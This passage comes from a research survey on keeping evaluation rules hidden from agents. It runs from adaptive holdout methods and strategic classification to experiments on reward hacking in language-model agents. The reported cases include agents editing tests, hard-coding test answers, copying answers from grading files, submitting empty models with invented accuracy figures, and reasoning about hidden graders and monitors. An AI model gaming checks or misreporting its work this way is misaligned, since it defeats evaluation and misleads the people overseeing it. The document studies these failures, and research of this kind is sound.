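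The Ladder did much better in experiments than its guarantee requires. Blum and Hardt adapted the boosting attack to work against it, and the reported score stayed within the range that luck would explain. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle, although that competition had already shown little overfitting. But the Ladder does not report small improvements, even real ones, and its guarantee covers only the best score so far, so a training process that needs a score for every candidate could not use it.

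The reusable holdout, from Dwork and colleagues, is meant for an analyst who has her own training set. She can ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a system's accuracy. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, calculates that average on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which she could have calculated herself, so she learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out figure with some noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

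The number of questions the scheme can answer grows exponentially with n, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits is at most proportional to n². Random submissions would usually score about 50 per cent on both sets of data, so with a threshold of, for example, 4 points, an analyst using wacky boosting would learn almost nothing. The scheme assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from one population and that the analyst has no other access to them. It suits an analyst who overfits only occasionally, because constant overfitting will exhaust the budget.

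Evaluators who want to return an accurate score every time can handle fewer submissions. An ordinary leaderboard can be badly wrong once the number of adaptively chosen submissions, k, is comparable to n. Feldman and colleagues report that adding noise reduces the worst-case error from about √(k/n) to about k^(1/4)/√n, which raises the limit to about n². Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *A Minimax Theory for Adaptive Data Analysis*, prove that when the scores are normally distributed, no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. More generally, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the population. The Ladder and the reusable holdout avoid this limit by giving no new information most of the time.

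Having many possible labels may also protect a test, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. Feldman and colleagues show that the number of submissions needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. On a test of 50,000 images with two labels, the accuracy of random guesses varies by about 0.22 percentage points, and a submitter can exploit that variation by keeping the best guesses. With 1,000 labels, it varies by only about 0.014 points.

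This result assumes that the attacker starts with no idea which label is right. On ImageNet, a test with 50,000 images and 1,000 labels, Feldman and colleagues gave their attack the predictions of a good existing model. The right label was often among the model's top two predictions, so the attack could treat hard images as a choice between two labels. Even so, their best attack gained only about 3 per cent in 5,000 submissions. A large number of labels therefore makes gaming harder, but less so for an attacker who already has a good idea of which labels are likely.

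All these methods keep the score on hidden cases close to the score that the same rule would give on fresh ones, but they don't correct flaws in the rule. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiments accepted one-word answers, and it would accept them just as often on new questions. A single-use test with that judge would give those answers a statistically accurate high score.

### Unpredictable rewards

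The theory of uncertain rules is mostly about people who weigh up what a change in their behaviour will earn them. Ederer and colleagues model an employer who tosses a coin between two pay rules for an employee with two tasks, and they first explain why a published rule would not work. The employer could get effort on both tasks by paying more for the one the employee finds harder, but only he knows which that is. If she offers two contracts and lets him choose, he will take the one that pays more for his easier task and work only on that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts with pay proportional to measured results can get both kinds of employee to work on both tasks.

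The coin toss can, because an employee who neglects one task risks a bad year. Suppose that only the task the coin selects earns anything. If both tasks get some effort, the difference between his efforts on them is

log(λ) ÷ (r × β),

where λ is how many times more costly he finds the harder task, r is his dislike of risk and β is the rate of pay. Take a task that is 20 per cent harder and a pay rate of 1. An employee with a risk aversion of 2 puts 0.26 units of effort into the easier task and 0.17 into the harder one. At a risk aversion of 8 the figures are 0.22 and 0.20. Below about 0.4 he gives up the harder task altogether, and the coin toss achieves nothing.

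The coin toss requires higher wages, which are not always worth paying. A published contract is usually better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, or if he would have balanced his efforts anyway. The results don't depend much on the employer keeping a promise to randomize. Ederer and colleagues find similar benefits when she picks the rule while he is working, or even after she has seen his results.

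The model covers a single period, so the employee has no chance to learn. Even over several periods he would have little to learn, because he already knows both pay rules and the odds. If the employer tossed the coin again each year, he couldn't use last year's result to predict this year's. The unpredictability of the toss protects the employer, and a leak of the rules would not reduce it.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, go further and publish everything. Strategic classification is the study of how to sort people who can alter what the classifier measures. In one of their examples, half the applicants are qualified and have a feature value of 2, and the rest are unqualified and have a value of 1. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, and an unqualified applicant must give up 0.5 to fake a 2. If the rule accepts only 2s,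 every unqualified applicant will fake one, and the rule will be right about half the applicants. No other rule without a lottery does better. If the rule instead accepts every 2 and each 1 with probability 0.5, faking a 2 raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5. That gain only matches what the applicant gives up, so nobody fakes. The rule is then right about all the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones, or 75 per cent in total.

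A lottery can also spare qualified people some effort. In another example, applicants have scores from 1 to 100, those with 50 or more are qualified, and raising a score by one point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. A fixed bar at 52 keeps out everyone unqualified, but qualified people with 50 or 51 have to spend effort to clear it. Another rule accepts a third of applicants at 49, two thirds at 50 and everyone from 51 up. An extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most a third, so nobody gains by raising their score. The drawback is that some qualified people at 50 are rejected. Braverman and Garg prove that, under simple assumptions about the effort needed to raise a score, some rule of this kind always does at least as well as any other when judged on both accuracy and the effort that qualified people waste.

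Unlike the employer's coin toss, this lottery depends on the evaluator's promise to use it. Once all the applicants have been honest, the evaluator would do better to drop the lottery and accept only the qualified. If applicants expect that, they will start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that every lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness. They suggest it may be easier to restrict evaluators to noisier information than to hold them to a lottery.

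This model also has only one round, but the rule is public from the start, so applicants have nothing more to discover over time. The protection comes from the difficulty of faking features. If applicants could change a feature with no difficulty, they would all adopt whatever value the rule accepted most often. The same is often true in training, because a language model can usually swap one phrase for another with no difficulty.

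Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, use both models to argue that AI benchmarks should keep their questions and answers private while publishing what they measure and why. They liken a hidden, changing test set to Braverman and Garg's lottery, because the same system could get a different score each time. The comparison is reasonable for a test that changes, but not for a fixed one. In both models the agent knows the rules and the odds and is uncertain only about the draw, whereas an agent can gradually work out a fixed secret.

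### Secret rules that people can infer

People could quickly work out some fixed secrets. In 2013 the *U.S. News* ranking of law schools gave 40 per cent of the weight to reputation, 25 to selectivity, 20 to graduates' jobs and 15 to resources. Suppose the magazine had hidden these weights but published each school's four component scores and its total. Because the weights add up to 100 per cent, anyone could have calculated them from three schools' results using basic algebra.

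People try to recover secret rules, though most are harder to recover than that. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit-scoring system SCHUFA. Ghalme and colleagues model a bank that keeps secret a rule designed to withstand gaming. Each applicant sees the details of m other people and whether the bank approved them, infers a rule from these examples, and changes his own application accordingly. The paper's *price of opacity* is the bank's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public.

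This price can be positive, even though applicants who don't know the rule are worse at gaming it. Suppose the bank wants to lend to people whose true credit score is at least 600, and anybody can add up to 50 points by cosmetic changes. It therefore sets the bar at 650. If it publishes the bar, everyone with a true score of 600 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes. Now suppose the bar is secret and applicants estimate it at 640. People between 600 and 640 will raise their scores to 640 and be refused. Those between 640 and 650 will think they have already passed, change nothing, and also be refused. A 10-point error in the estimate therefore shuts out every qualified applicant whose true score is below 650.

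If applicants guess 660 instead, those between 600 and 610 will assume they can't reach the bar and won't try. In both cases the estimated rule disagrees with the real one about only a narrow band of scores. But people who adjust their applications aim for the lowest score they think will pass, so a small error in that estimate affects many of them. Ghalme and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever secrecy changes an applicant's outcome, it turns an approval into a refusal. This hurts the bank when most of those applicants are qualified and helps it when most are not.

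They tested the model on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending website, and simulated how applicants would change their details. When applicants had only a few examples to learn from, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points, and the bank refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a public rule. One simulated applicant would have got her loan if she had left her application alone. All but one of the people she could learn from had been refused, so she wrongly concluded that she needed to change it, and the bank refused her because of the change. People with few connections on the site were especially disadvantaged. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues on how unequal access to past decisions can make the results unfair to whole groups.

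Secrecy is not always a mistake, because Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which the secret rule was more accurate than the best public one. The bank in the model sets its bar as if everyone knew the rule, and then hides the rule. If it could predict what applicants would infer, it could choose a rule that allowed for their errors. Ghalme and colleagues consider that unrealistic, because a bank that hides its rule doesn't know what applicants believe about it.

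This is the only one of the three models in which people can learn about a hidden rule, and they do all their learning before they act. Each applicant studies m examples and responds once, and the bank never changes its rule. If a larger m represents a secret rule that has been in use for longer, the price of opacity fell with time but was still about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 examples. With that many examples, most applicants changed their details in the right direction, but many still didn't change them enough to pass.

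## Experiments that hide tests or answers from language-model agents

A language-model agent can read files and write and run programs, whereas loan applicants guessing at a secret rule can learn only from other people's results. Researchers can therefore control exactly what the agent sees and measure how often it games the evaluation. Most of these experiments use programming tasks, because a computer can grade them.

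In a typical task, the agent receives a description of what a program should do, or a bug report, and writes code. The grader then runs the code on a set of test inputs and compares each output with the expected one. If the task is to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, one test might check that it accepts 7 and another that it rejects 9. The agent succeeds if its code passes every test. Since the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs, code that only looked up 7 and 9 in a table would also pass.

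An evaluator can hide the tests, the reference solution (correct code already written for the task), or the results of earlier attempts. In everyday programming, an agent can often read the tests and sometimes edit them.

### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

When an agent's code passes the tests but doesn't work, it can be hard to tell gaming from an honest mistake. To avoid this problem, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from tasks that nobody can pass honestly. They had a language model alter the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. In one version, it changed a single expected answer, so that a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the other, it kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so that the same input had to produce both 4 and 5. They told agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain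 if a test conflicted with the description, so any pass counted as cheating.

Agents cheated often on 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed by cheating on 76 per cent of the tasks with one altered answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On 103 shorter problems with one altered answer, the rate was 2.9 per cent. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory versions of the short problems fell from 92 per cent under a looser prompt to 1 per cent under the strictest one.

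Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. One created a value that counted as equal to any text. Another counted how many times the test had called its function and returned a different answer on the second call. An agent that hadn't read the test would be unlikely to write that counter, since it would have no reason to expect a second call with a different correct answer.

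Zhong and colleagues then varied agents' access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which had been the main way Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated, but agents could still write code to suit particular tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, and most of the remaining passes seem to have come from code written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. Unlike read-only access, hiding the tests also lowered agents' scores on the original versions of the tasks, probably because tests contain details that a bug report leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message.

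In the standard set-up, agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues don't describe a different arrangement for hidden tests. Even so, this feedback would have given an agent little help. If a hidden test requires 5 where the right answer is 4, the agent learns that it failed but not which answer would pass, and it has only ten attempts to guess. When agents could read the tests, letting them resubmit raised the average cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.

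Zhong and colleagues did not train any models on these tasks, so nothing reinforced answers that happened to pass. Their result is good evidence that hiding tests stops an agent from gaming them by reading them, but it is little evidence about whether a model could learn to game hidden tests through training. A training run can collect thousands of scores from hidden tests, and in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, models learned to exploit faulty graders that the prompts never mentioned.

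### Hidden tests as a check on visible ones

Hidden tests also help detect gaming of visible ones, because copied answers don't work on new inputs. *X-Coder* (2026) describes an inspection of 700 solutions from a model trained on competitive programming by reinforcement learning. It reports signs of gaming in 60 of them, mostly sample answers copied straight into the code. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution.

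In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used the same idea on much larger programs. The 30 tasks ranged from a program of about 1,500 lines for reading data files to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Agents worked against visible tests that checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the task description required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Giving agents more rounds of work did not reliably close the gap.

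Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure. An agent may build every feature honestly but fail to fit them together, and weaker models had larger gaps. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that incomplete solutions also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, so they look for direct signs before calling it cheating. In either case, the hidden tests remained a sound measure because their results never went back to the agent, but they did nothing to stop agents from gaming the visible tests.

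### What the answer is worth to an attacker

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, varied access to the answer rather than to the tests. He asked language models to attack 49 SWE-bench tasks by writing patches (changes to the code) that passed the tests without fixing the bug. The models could read the bug report and the tests that a fix had to pass. In most runs they also received the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with a label saying that the exploit must not be this fix. Rajan then ran the passing patches on up to a dozen other inputs, and called a task hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix.

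| Attacker | Excerpt of the fix | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shown | 14 of 49 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Shown | 32 of 49 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Withheld | 24 of 49 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5, the stronger model, are averages of three runs. The last column is a stricter count, because a patch that differs from the reference fix on an unrelated input may still be valid.

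Withholding the excerpt lowered the number of hackable tasks from about 28 to 16. On roughly eight of the lost tasks, the attacker could no longer pass the tests. On the other four or five, it passed only with patches that behaved like the reference fix. Without the excerpt, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31 per cent) were the reference fix itself, compared with 6 of 141 when it had the excerpt. The attacker labelled one patch "minimal true fix". When a bug is small, the shortest code that passes the tests is often the correct repair, and an attacker that doesn't know the repair can't deliberately avoid it. The attacker may also have remembered some of the fixes, since they are public.

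The model's capability mattered at least as much as access to the excerpt. Sonnet 5.5 found more hackable tasks without the excerpt than Sonnet 4 did with it. The difference is small on the stricter count, and Rajan ran Sonnet 4 only once, so the ranking could change with more data. Still, an evaluator who tests a secret only against current models may overestimate how well it will protect the evaluation from more capable ones.

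In all of these runs the attacker could read the tests. Rajan also attacked two benchmarks without showing the attacker the grader. Terminal-Bench 4.1 gives agents tasks at a computer's command line, and a related benchmark does the same for scientific work. Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on 2 of 62 Terminal-Bench tasks and 1 of 67 science tasks, in each case only after reading the grader. In a longer attack on the science tasks, Rajan told an agent to work out how each grader operated, build its own imitation and try at least three kinds of attack without reading the tests. The agent had up to an hour and one attempt per task, and scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished.

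Some of these graders did have flaws. For 40 of the science tasks, Rajan spoiled the correct outputs in simple ways, such as scaling numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows. He then ran 780 spoiled versions through the real graders, and five accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of the five checked only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, and it gave full marks when every location in the answer was missing. The agent had attacked four of those five tasks without finding a flaw.

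A simple program with no information about the graders found flaws that a capable reasoning agent had missed. It had the large advantages of starting from a correct answer and getting a verdict on every variation. An agent in training usually lacks the correct answer but does get the verdicts. Keeping the grader secret seems to have worked well here against an agent that had one attempt to find an exploit by reasoning, but it left the flaws open to anything that could try many variations.

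### Flaws that agents come across while working

Secrecy also depends on keeping the grader's files out of the model's reach. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models office-like computing tasks, such as searching logs and preparing data. The instructions didn't mention evaluation or exploits, and every task could be solved honestly. But the workspace also contained files connected with the grading, as it does in some public benchmarks.

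In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records and list their identifiers. The honest method takes about eight steps. The model listed the contents of the folder, noticed a file of grading data that the instructions had not mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with plausible, invented figures. Both agents found the flaw by looking around for a way to do the job, as a programmer might on any unfamiliar project.

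Exploitation rates ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's design and early training but has had much less reinforcement learning. This difference is consistent with the idea that models rewarded for longer for passing checks are more likely to look for ways around them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training differs in other ways too.

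One of Thaman's results suggests that hiding a check can increase exploitation. Agents worked through chains of up to seven linked tasks, and exploitation rose sharply when a chain reached five. The fifth task was the first that the grader checked with data the agent could not see, such as a hidden set of examples. Thaman suggests that agents check their own work when they can, and turn to shortcuts when they cannot tell whether an honest attempt has succeeded. But the fifth task also differed from the earlier ones in content, and there were only five chains of each length per model. A better test would compare results on the same task with the checks hidden and with them visible.

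Thaman then made the workspace harder to exploit by removing grading files, protecting the grader from changes, checking each step and randomly varying intermediate results. Together these measures cut exploitation from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs. Restricting file access alone reduced it by 37 per cent. Success on the tasks hardly changed (83.2 per cent before and 82.8 after), whereas hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* had made honest work harder. This is probably because agents did not need the files Thaman hid for the task, while programmers also use a software project's tests to learn what the code is supposed to do.

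Agents that keep a memory can also learn from scores without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, carrying notes from one game to the next. The set-up contained a planted loophole that exposed the solution. Models often needed several games of wins and losses to find it, and after using it once they almost always used it again, so a single-game test would have missed much of this behavior.

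### Training on one set of tests and scoring on another

The agents' underlying models did not change during these experiments. Other researchers have trained models on one set of tests and evaluated them on another, much as the experiments on complex judges used a second, more trusted judge.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small language models on 250 short programming tasks. One group earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a larger set, about 105 per task. Zhang then scored both groups with the larger kind of test set on tasks neither had trained on.

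The weaker tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but on the new tasks the two groups finished only 0.20 points apart. About 15 per cent of the programs that earned a reward from the weaker tests failed the larger set. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these in the main experiment and judged that nearly half were actually wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the larger tests. The wrong programs' share of all rewarded programs hardly changed in 400 steps of training. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and Zhang found no code written to trick the tests.

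The replicator equation may explain why the mistakes didn't spread. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. Wrong programs had an advantage only when no correct program passed, which happened in about 12 per cent of the groups of answers that contained at least one pass. A flaw can therefore raise scores throughout training without the model learning to exploit it further. Zhang's models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a longer run or a stronger model might give different results.

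Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that gaming grew during training when the exploit was easier than the task. Each of their puzzles describes several trains, some going east and others west. The model has to state a rule that explains the difference, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. The weaker of two graders checked only whether the model's answer gave the right directions for the listed trains, so an answer that named the eastbound trains passed without stating a rule.

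Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, changing only the grader. With the weaker grader, the model began partway through training to list names instead of giving a rule, and it did so increasingly often. The stricter grader renamed the trains and cars before checking the answer. Real rules still passed after the renaming but lists of names failed, and gaming stayed near zero. The renaming doesn't have to be secret, because a model that knew about it would still have to guess the new names, much as the employee who knows both pay rules still can't predict the coin toss.

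The same behavior appeared in finished models. GPT-5 mini gave no such answers at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the highest. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list of names as a rule, which would make the list harder for a person to notice.

### Whether training needs examples of the exploit

The exploits in Zhang's study and in Helff and colleagues' study were wrong or empty answers that a model might easily produce by accident. Tampering with a test takes several steps that look deliberate, and training can't reinforce tampering if the model never tries it. Khalifa and colleagues studied whether models would discover tampering on their own. They gave models arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. Each puzzle consisted of two files that the model could read and rewrite, one with the numbers and the target and the other with the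 test. The training reward came from running the test. The researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle, but never used that result in training.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The others got better at the puzzles, although the exploit was available throughout. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that had not cheated to imitate 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2 per cent) that passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but within about 100 steps several had begun to exploit the test, and two reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training. One model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, never began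 cheating.

A few examples were enough to start the cheating, and training then made it more frequent because a cheating answer earns full marks even on puzzles the model can't solve. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved more puzzles than with any other remedy they tried.

The examples also affected which exploit the models used. A model that had learned from examples almost always rewrote the test to accept any answer. One that had discovered cheating by itself instead changed the target to a number it could reach. This supports the idea that trial and error finds exploits close to what a model already does, since changing a number in the puzzle file is a smaller step than rewriting the test.

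Hiding and protecting the test file would have blocked one of these exploits, but not necessarily others. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover models that receive only the results of hidden tests. Some results suggest that the models can cheat in different ways. After training, the researchers gave some of the models ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests, and these models sometimes copied the expected answers into their code. For one model, cheating rose from 4 to 41 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

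### Telling models about exploits

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks after giving them hints about the available exploits. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used the same setup with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 problems whose tests contained wrong answers. The prompt mentioned tricks such as ending the program before the tests could run. Some models were first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses.

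The models that had studied the documents learned to cheat sooner and more reliably. Nearly all of their training runs showed cheating after 10 to 15 steps, while some runs without the documents never did. Jose and Stastny attribute this difference to both the information about exploits and the favourable description of them. The favourable description may have mattered, because every model had already received hints about the exploits in its prompt. The experiment can't separate the two effects and has no group without hints.

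EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar result on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Models from the Qwen family learned to game the tests very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for ways to do it. Like the documents, such a request gives a model both information and permission. Not mentioning exploits may therefore slow the learning of exploits both because the model has to find them itself and because it is less willing to try.

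How long this delay lasts depends on whether the model ever produces the exploit. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), the prompts of mathematics problems contained hints that gave away the answer, some harder to use than others. The paper reports that models took much longer to exploit the harder hints, but that every version of the training ended with nearly full reward. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, most of the models that had seen no examples of cheating finished training without discovering it.

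## Studies of models that reason about a grader they cannot see

Language models can also guess what a grader will check without being given any hints. Many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes contains such guesses. Training still uses only scores, but if a model scores better when it guesses what the grader rewards, training will reinforce the guessing.

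### Metagaming during the training of o3

In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in front of it. They borrowed the word from tabletop games, where players metagame when they choose a move using knowledge from outside the story, such as how the organiser usually designs traps. The term covers more than suspecting a test. A model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might notice a violation is metagaming, even if it draws no conclusion about whether anyone is testing it.

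Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. They tested successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on hard engineering tasks and on alignment tests, which tempt a model to deceive people or break rules. They then used an automated monitor to search the chains of thought for metagaming.

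Metagaming increased on both the alignment tests and the engineering tasks. One form of it, remarking that a scenario looked like an alignment test, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on the alignment tests, although this stage of training included no alignment tests, and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. By the end of the stage, metagaming of some kind appeared in 62.1 per cent of samples from a test with an impossible programming task and 54.9 per cent from a test about falsifying records. The model's reasoning in the records test had not become noticeably longer, so more thinking alone does not explain the increase there.

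Some of the guesses were detailed. In the impossible programming task, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and whether they would catch its workaround for the requirements. In another test, it had to complete a survey privately and then give a review board a copy of its answers. It considered lying in the copy, but reasoned that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two versions. In the records test, it speculated that the scoring might use a language model to judge how believable its answer was, or look for certain keywords. Later checkpoints also searched their surroundings more often for a grader they assumed existed.

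These guesses could easily be wrong. A model might recognize an alignment test in which it should refuse a dangerous instruction, yet conclude that the grader rewards obedience. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't report how often the guesses were wrong, but they report that the successful reward hacking they observed stayed very low across all the training environments. So although the model guessed more, it didn't game its graders much more. Guessing may have raised its scores legitimately, since thinking about what a grader will check is often much like reading the task carefully.

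### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A chain of thought is an incomplete record of why a model acts. On tests designed to reveal interest in the grader, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took a final action aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) therefore tried changing what models believed about the grader to see whether their behaviour changed. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

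Most of their experiments used harmless choices of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list in one line, called a comprehension, or item by item in a loop. The researchers described a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewarded comprehensions while another authority, such as the users, preferred loops. A language model expanded each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions. The documents described only what the authorities wanted, not how AI models behaved, so that the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

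Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models tend to distrust such statements. Some models treated them as a trap and sided with the users, reasoning that the real evaluator would reward this.

The second authority is there to rule out a misreading. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may start writing them because it infers that users like them too. This happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted them. When the documents give the two authorities opposing preferences, the model can't please both.

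For a behaviour f, the *grader gap* is

rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other authority opposes it − rate of f when their preferences are swapped.

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. One experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. At a late checkpoint of o3, the first copy broke its promise 87 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent, a gap of 78 points. At an early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points.

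The researchers usually report the gap on a scale based on odds, because a rate close to zero or 100 per cent has little room to move. The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. The belief about the grader multiplied these odds by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one.

Style choices followed the same trend. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap grew when the grader was one of the two authorities. It changed comparatively little when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but doubtful on others, and all the checkpoints came from a single training run.

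Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that Kimi learned to reward hack less strongly.

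### Learned habits and deliberate strategies

A model can game its grader out of habit, without reasoning about rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that always adds an instruction to skip difficult tests. If the instruction raised its scores in training, the model will keep adding it whether or not it knows why it works. A reward-seeking model, on the other hand, may never game anything, because it behaves well wherever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. In another example, a user asked an o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

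Hiding the grading rule will not remove a habit that blind selection has produced, but it may weaken a strategy, because a strategy depends on accurate beliefs about the grader. The documents in the experiment never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps in Redwood's models suggest that the training produced more than a habit of editing them.

Some critics think researchers read too much strategy into this behaviour. Models often overstate their success and keep doing so after a user says he dislikes it. A model that was flexibly pursuing approval would presumably adapt, so the behaviour looks more like a reflex left over from training. Critics also object to the concept of metagaming, because a model receives only text, and working out where the text came from is part of understanding it. Whether a thought about hidden tests falls "outside" the scenario depends on what the scenario's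 author had in mind, which the model cannot determine.

Reflexes alone can't easily explain the grader gap, because a reflex would not reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader did. But critics can still doubt how much of a model's everyday behaviour this result explains, because the experiment used mostly short programming tasks and the training on false documents may have changed the models in other ways.

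The objection to the concept has some force, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya admit that in some transcripts they could not tell whether the model thought it was in training. Other transcripts are easier to classify. In one, the model was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, but obeyed after reasoning that somebody could see what it ran. The model understood the instruction and was weighing the chance of getting caught. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't claim that metagaming is harmful in itself.

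### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes training tasks in which the model speculated about a grader that nobody had mentioned. The tasks did contain some clues, such as a computer with only one usable application and unusually detailed instructions. While scheduling a social media post, an early version of the model listed four things that "the grader probably checks", all taken from the user's own instructions. That list was harmless, but in another task the model attended to the imagined grader instead of the user. When asked to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, it considered how to satisfy a grader whose clock might be wrong, rather than asking the user about the date.

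Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was thinking about a grader without saying so. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, at 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5 per cent of the episodes, it found signs that the model was thinking about a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. A further check found that the model appeared to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader in 0.5 per cent of all the episodes. This figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates.

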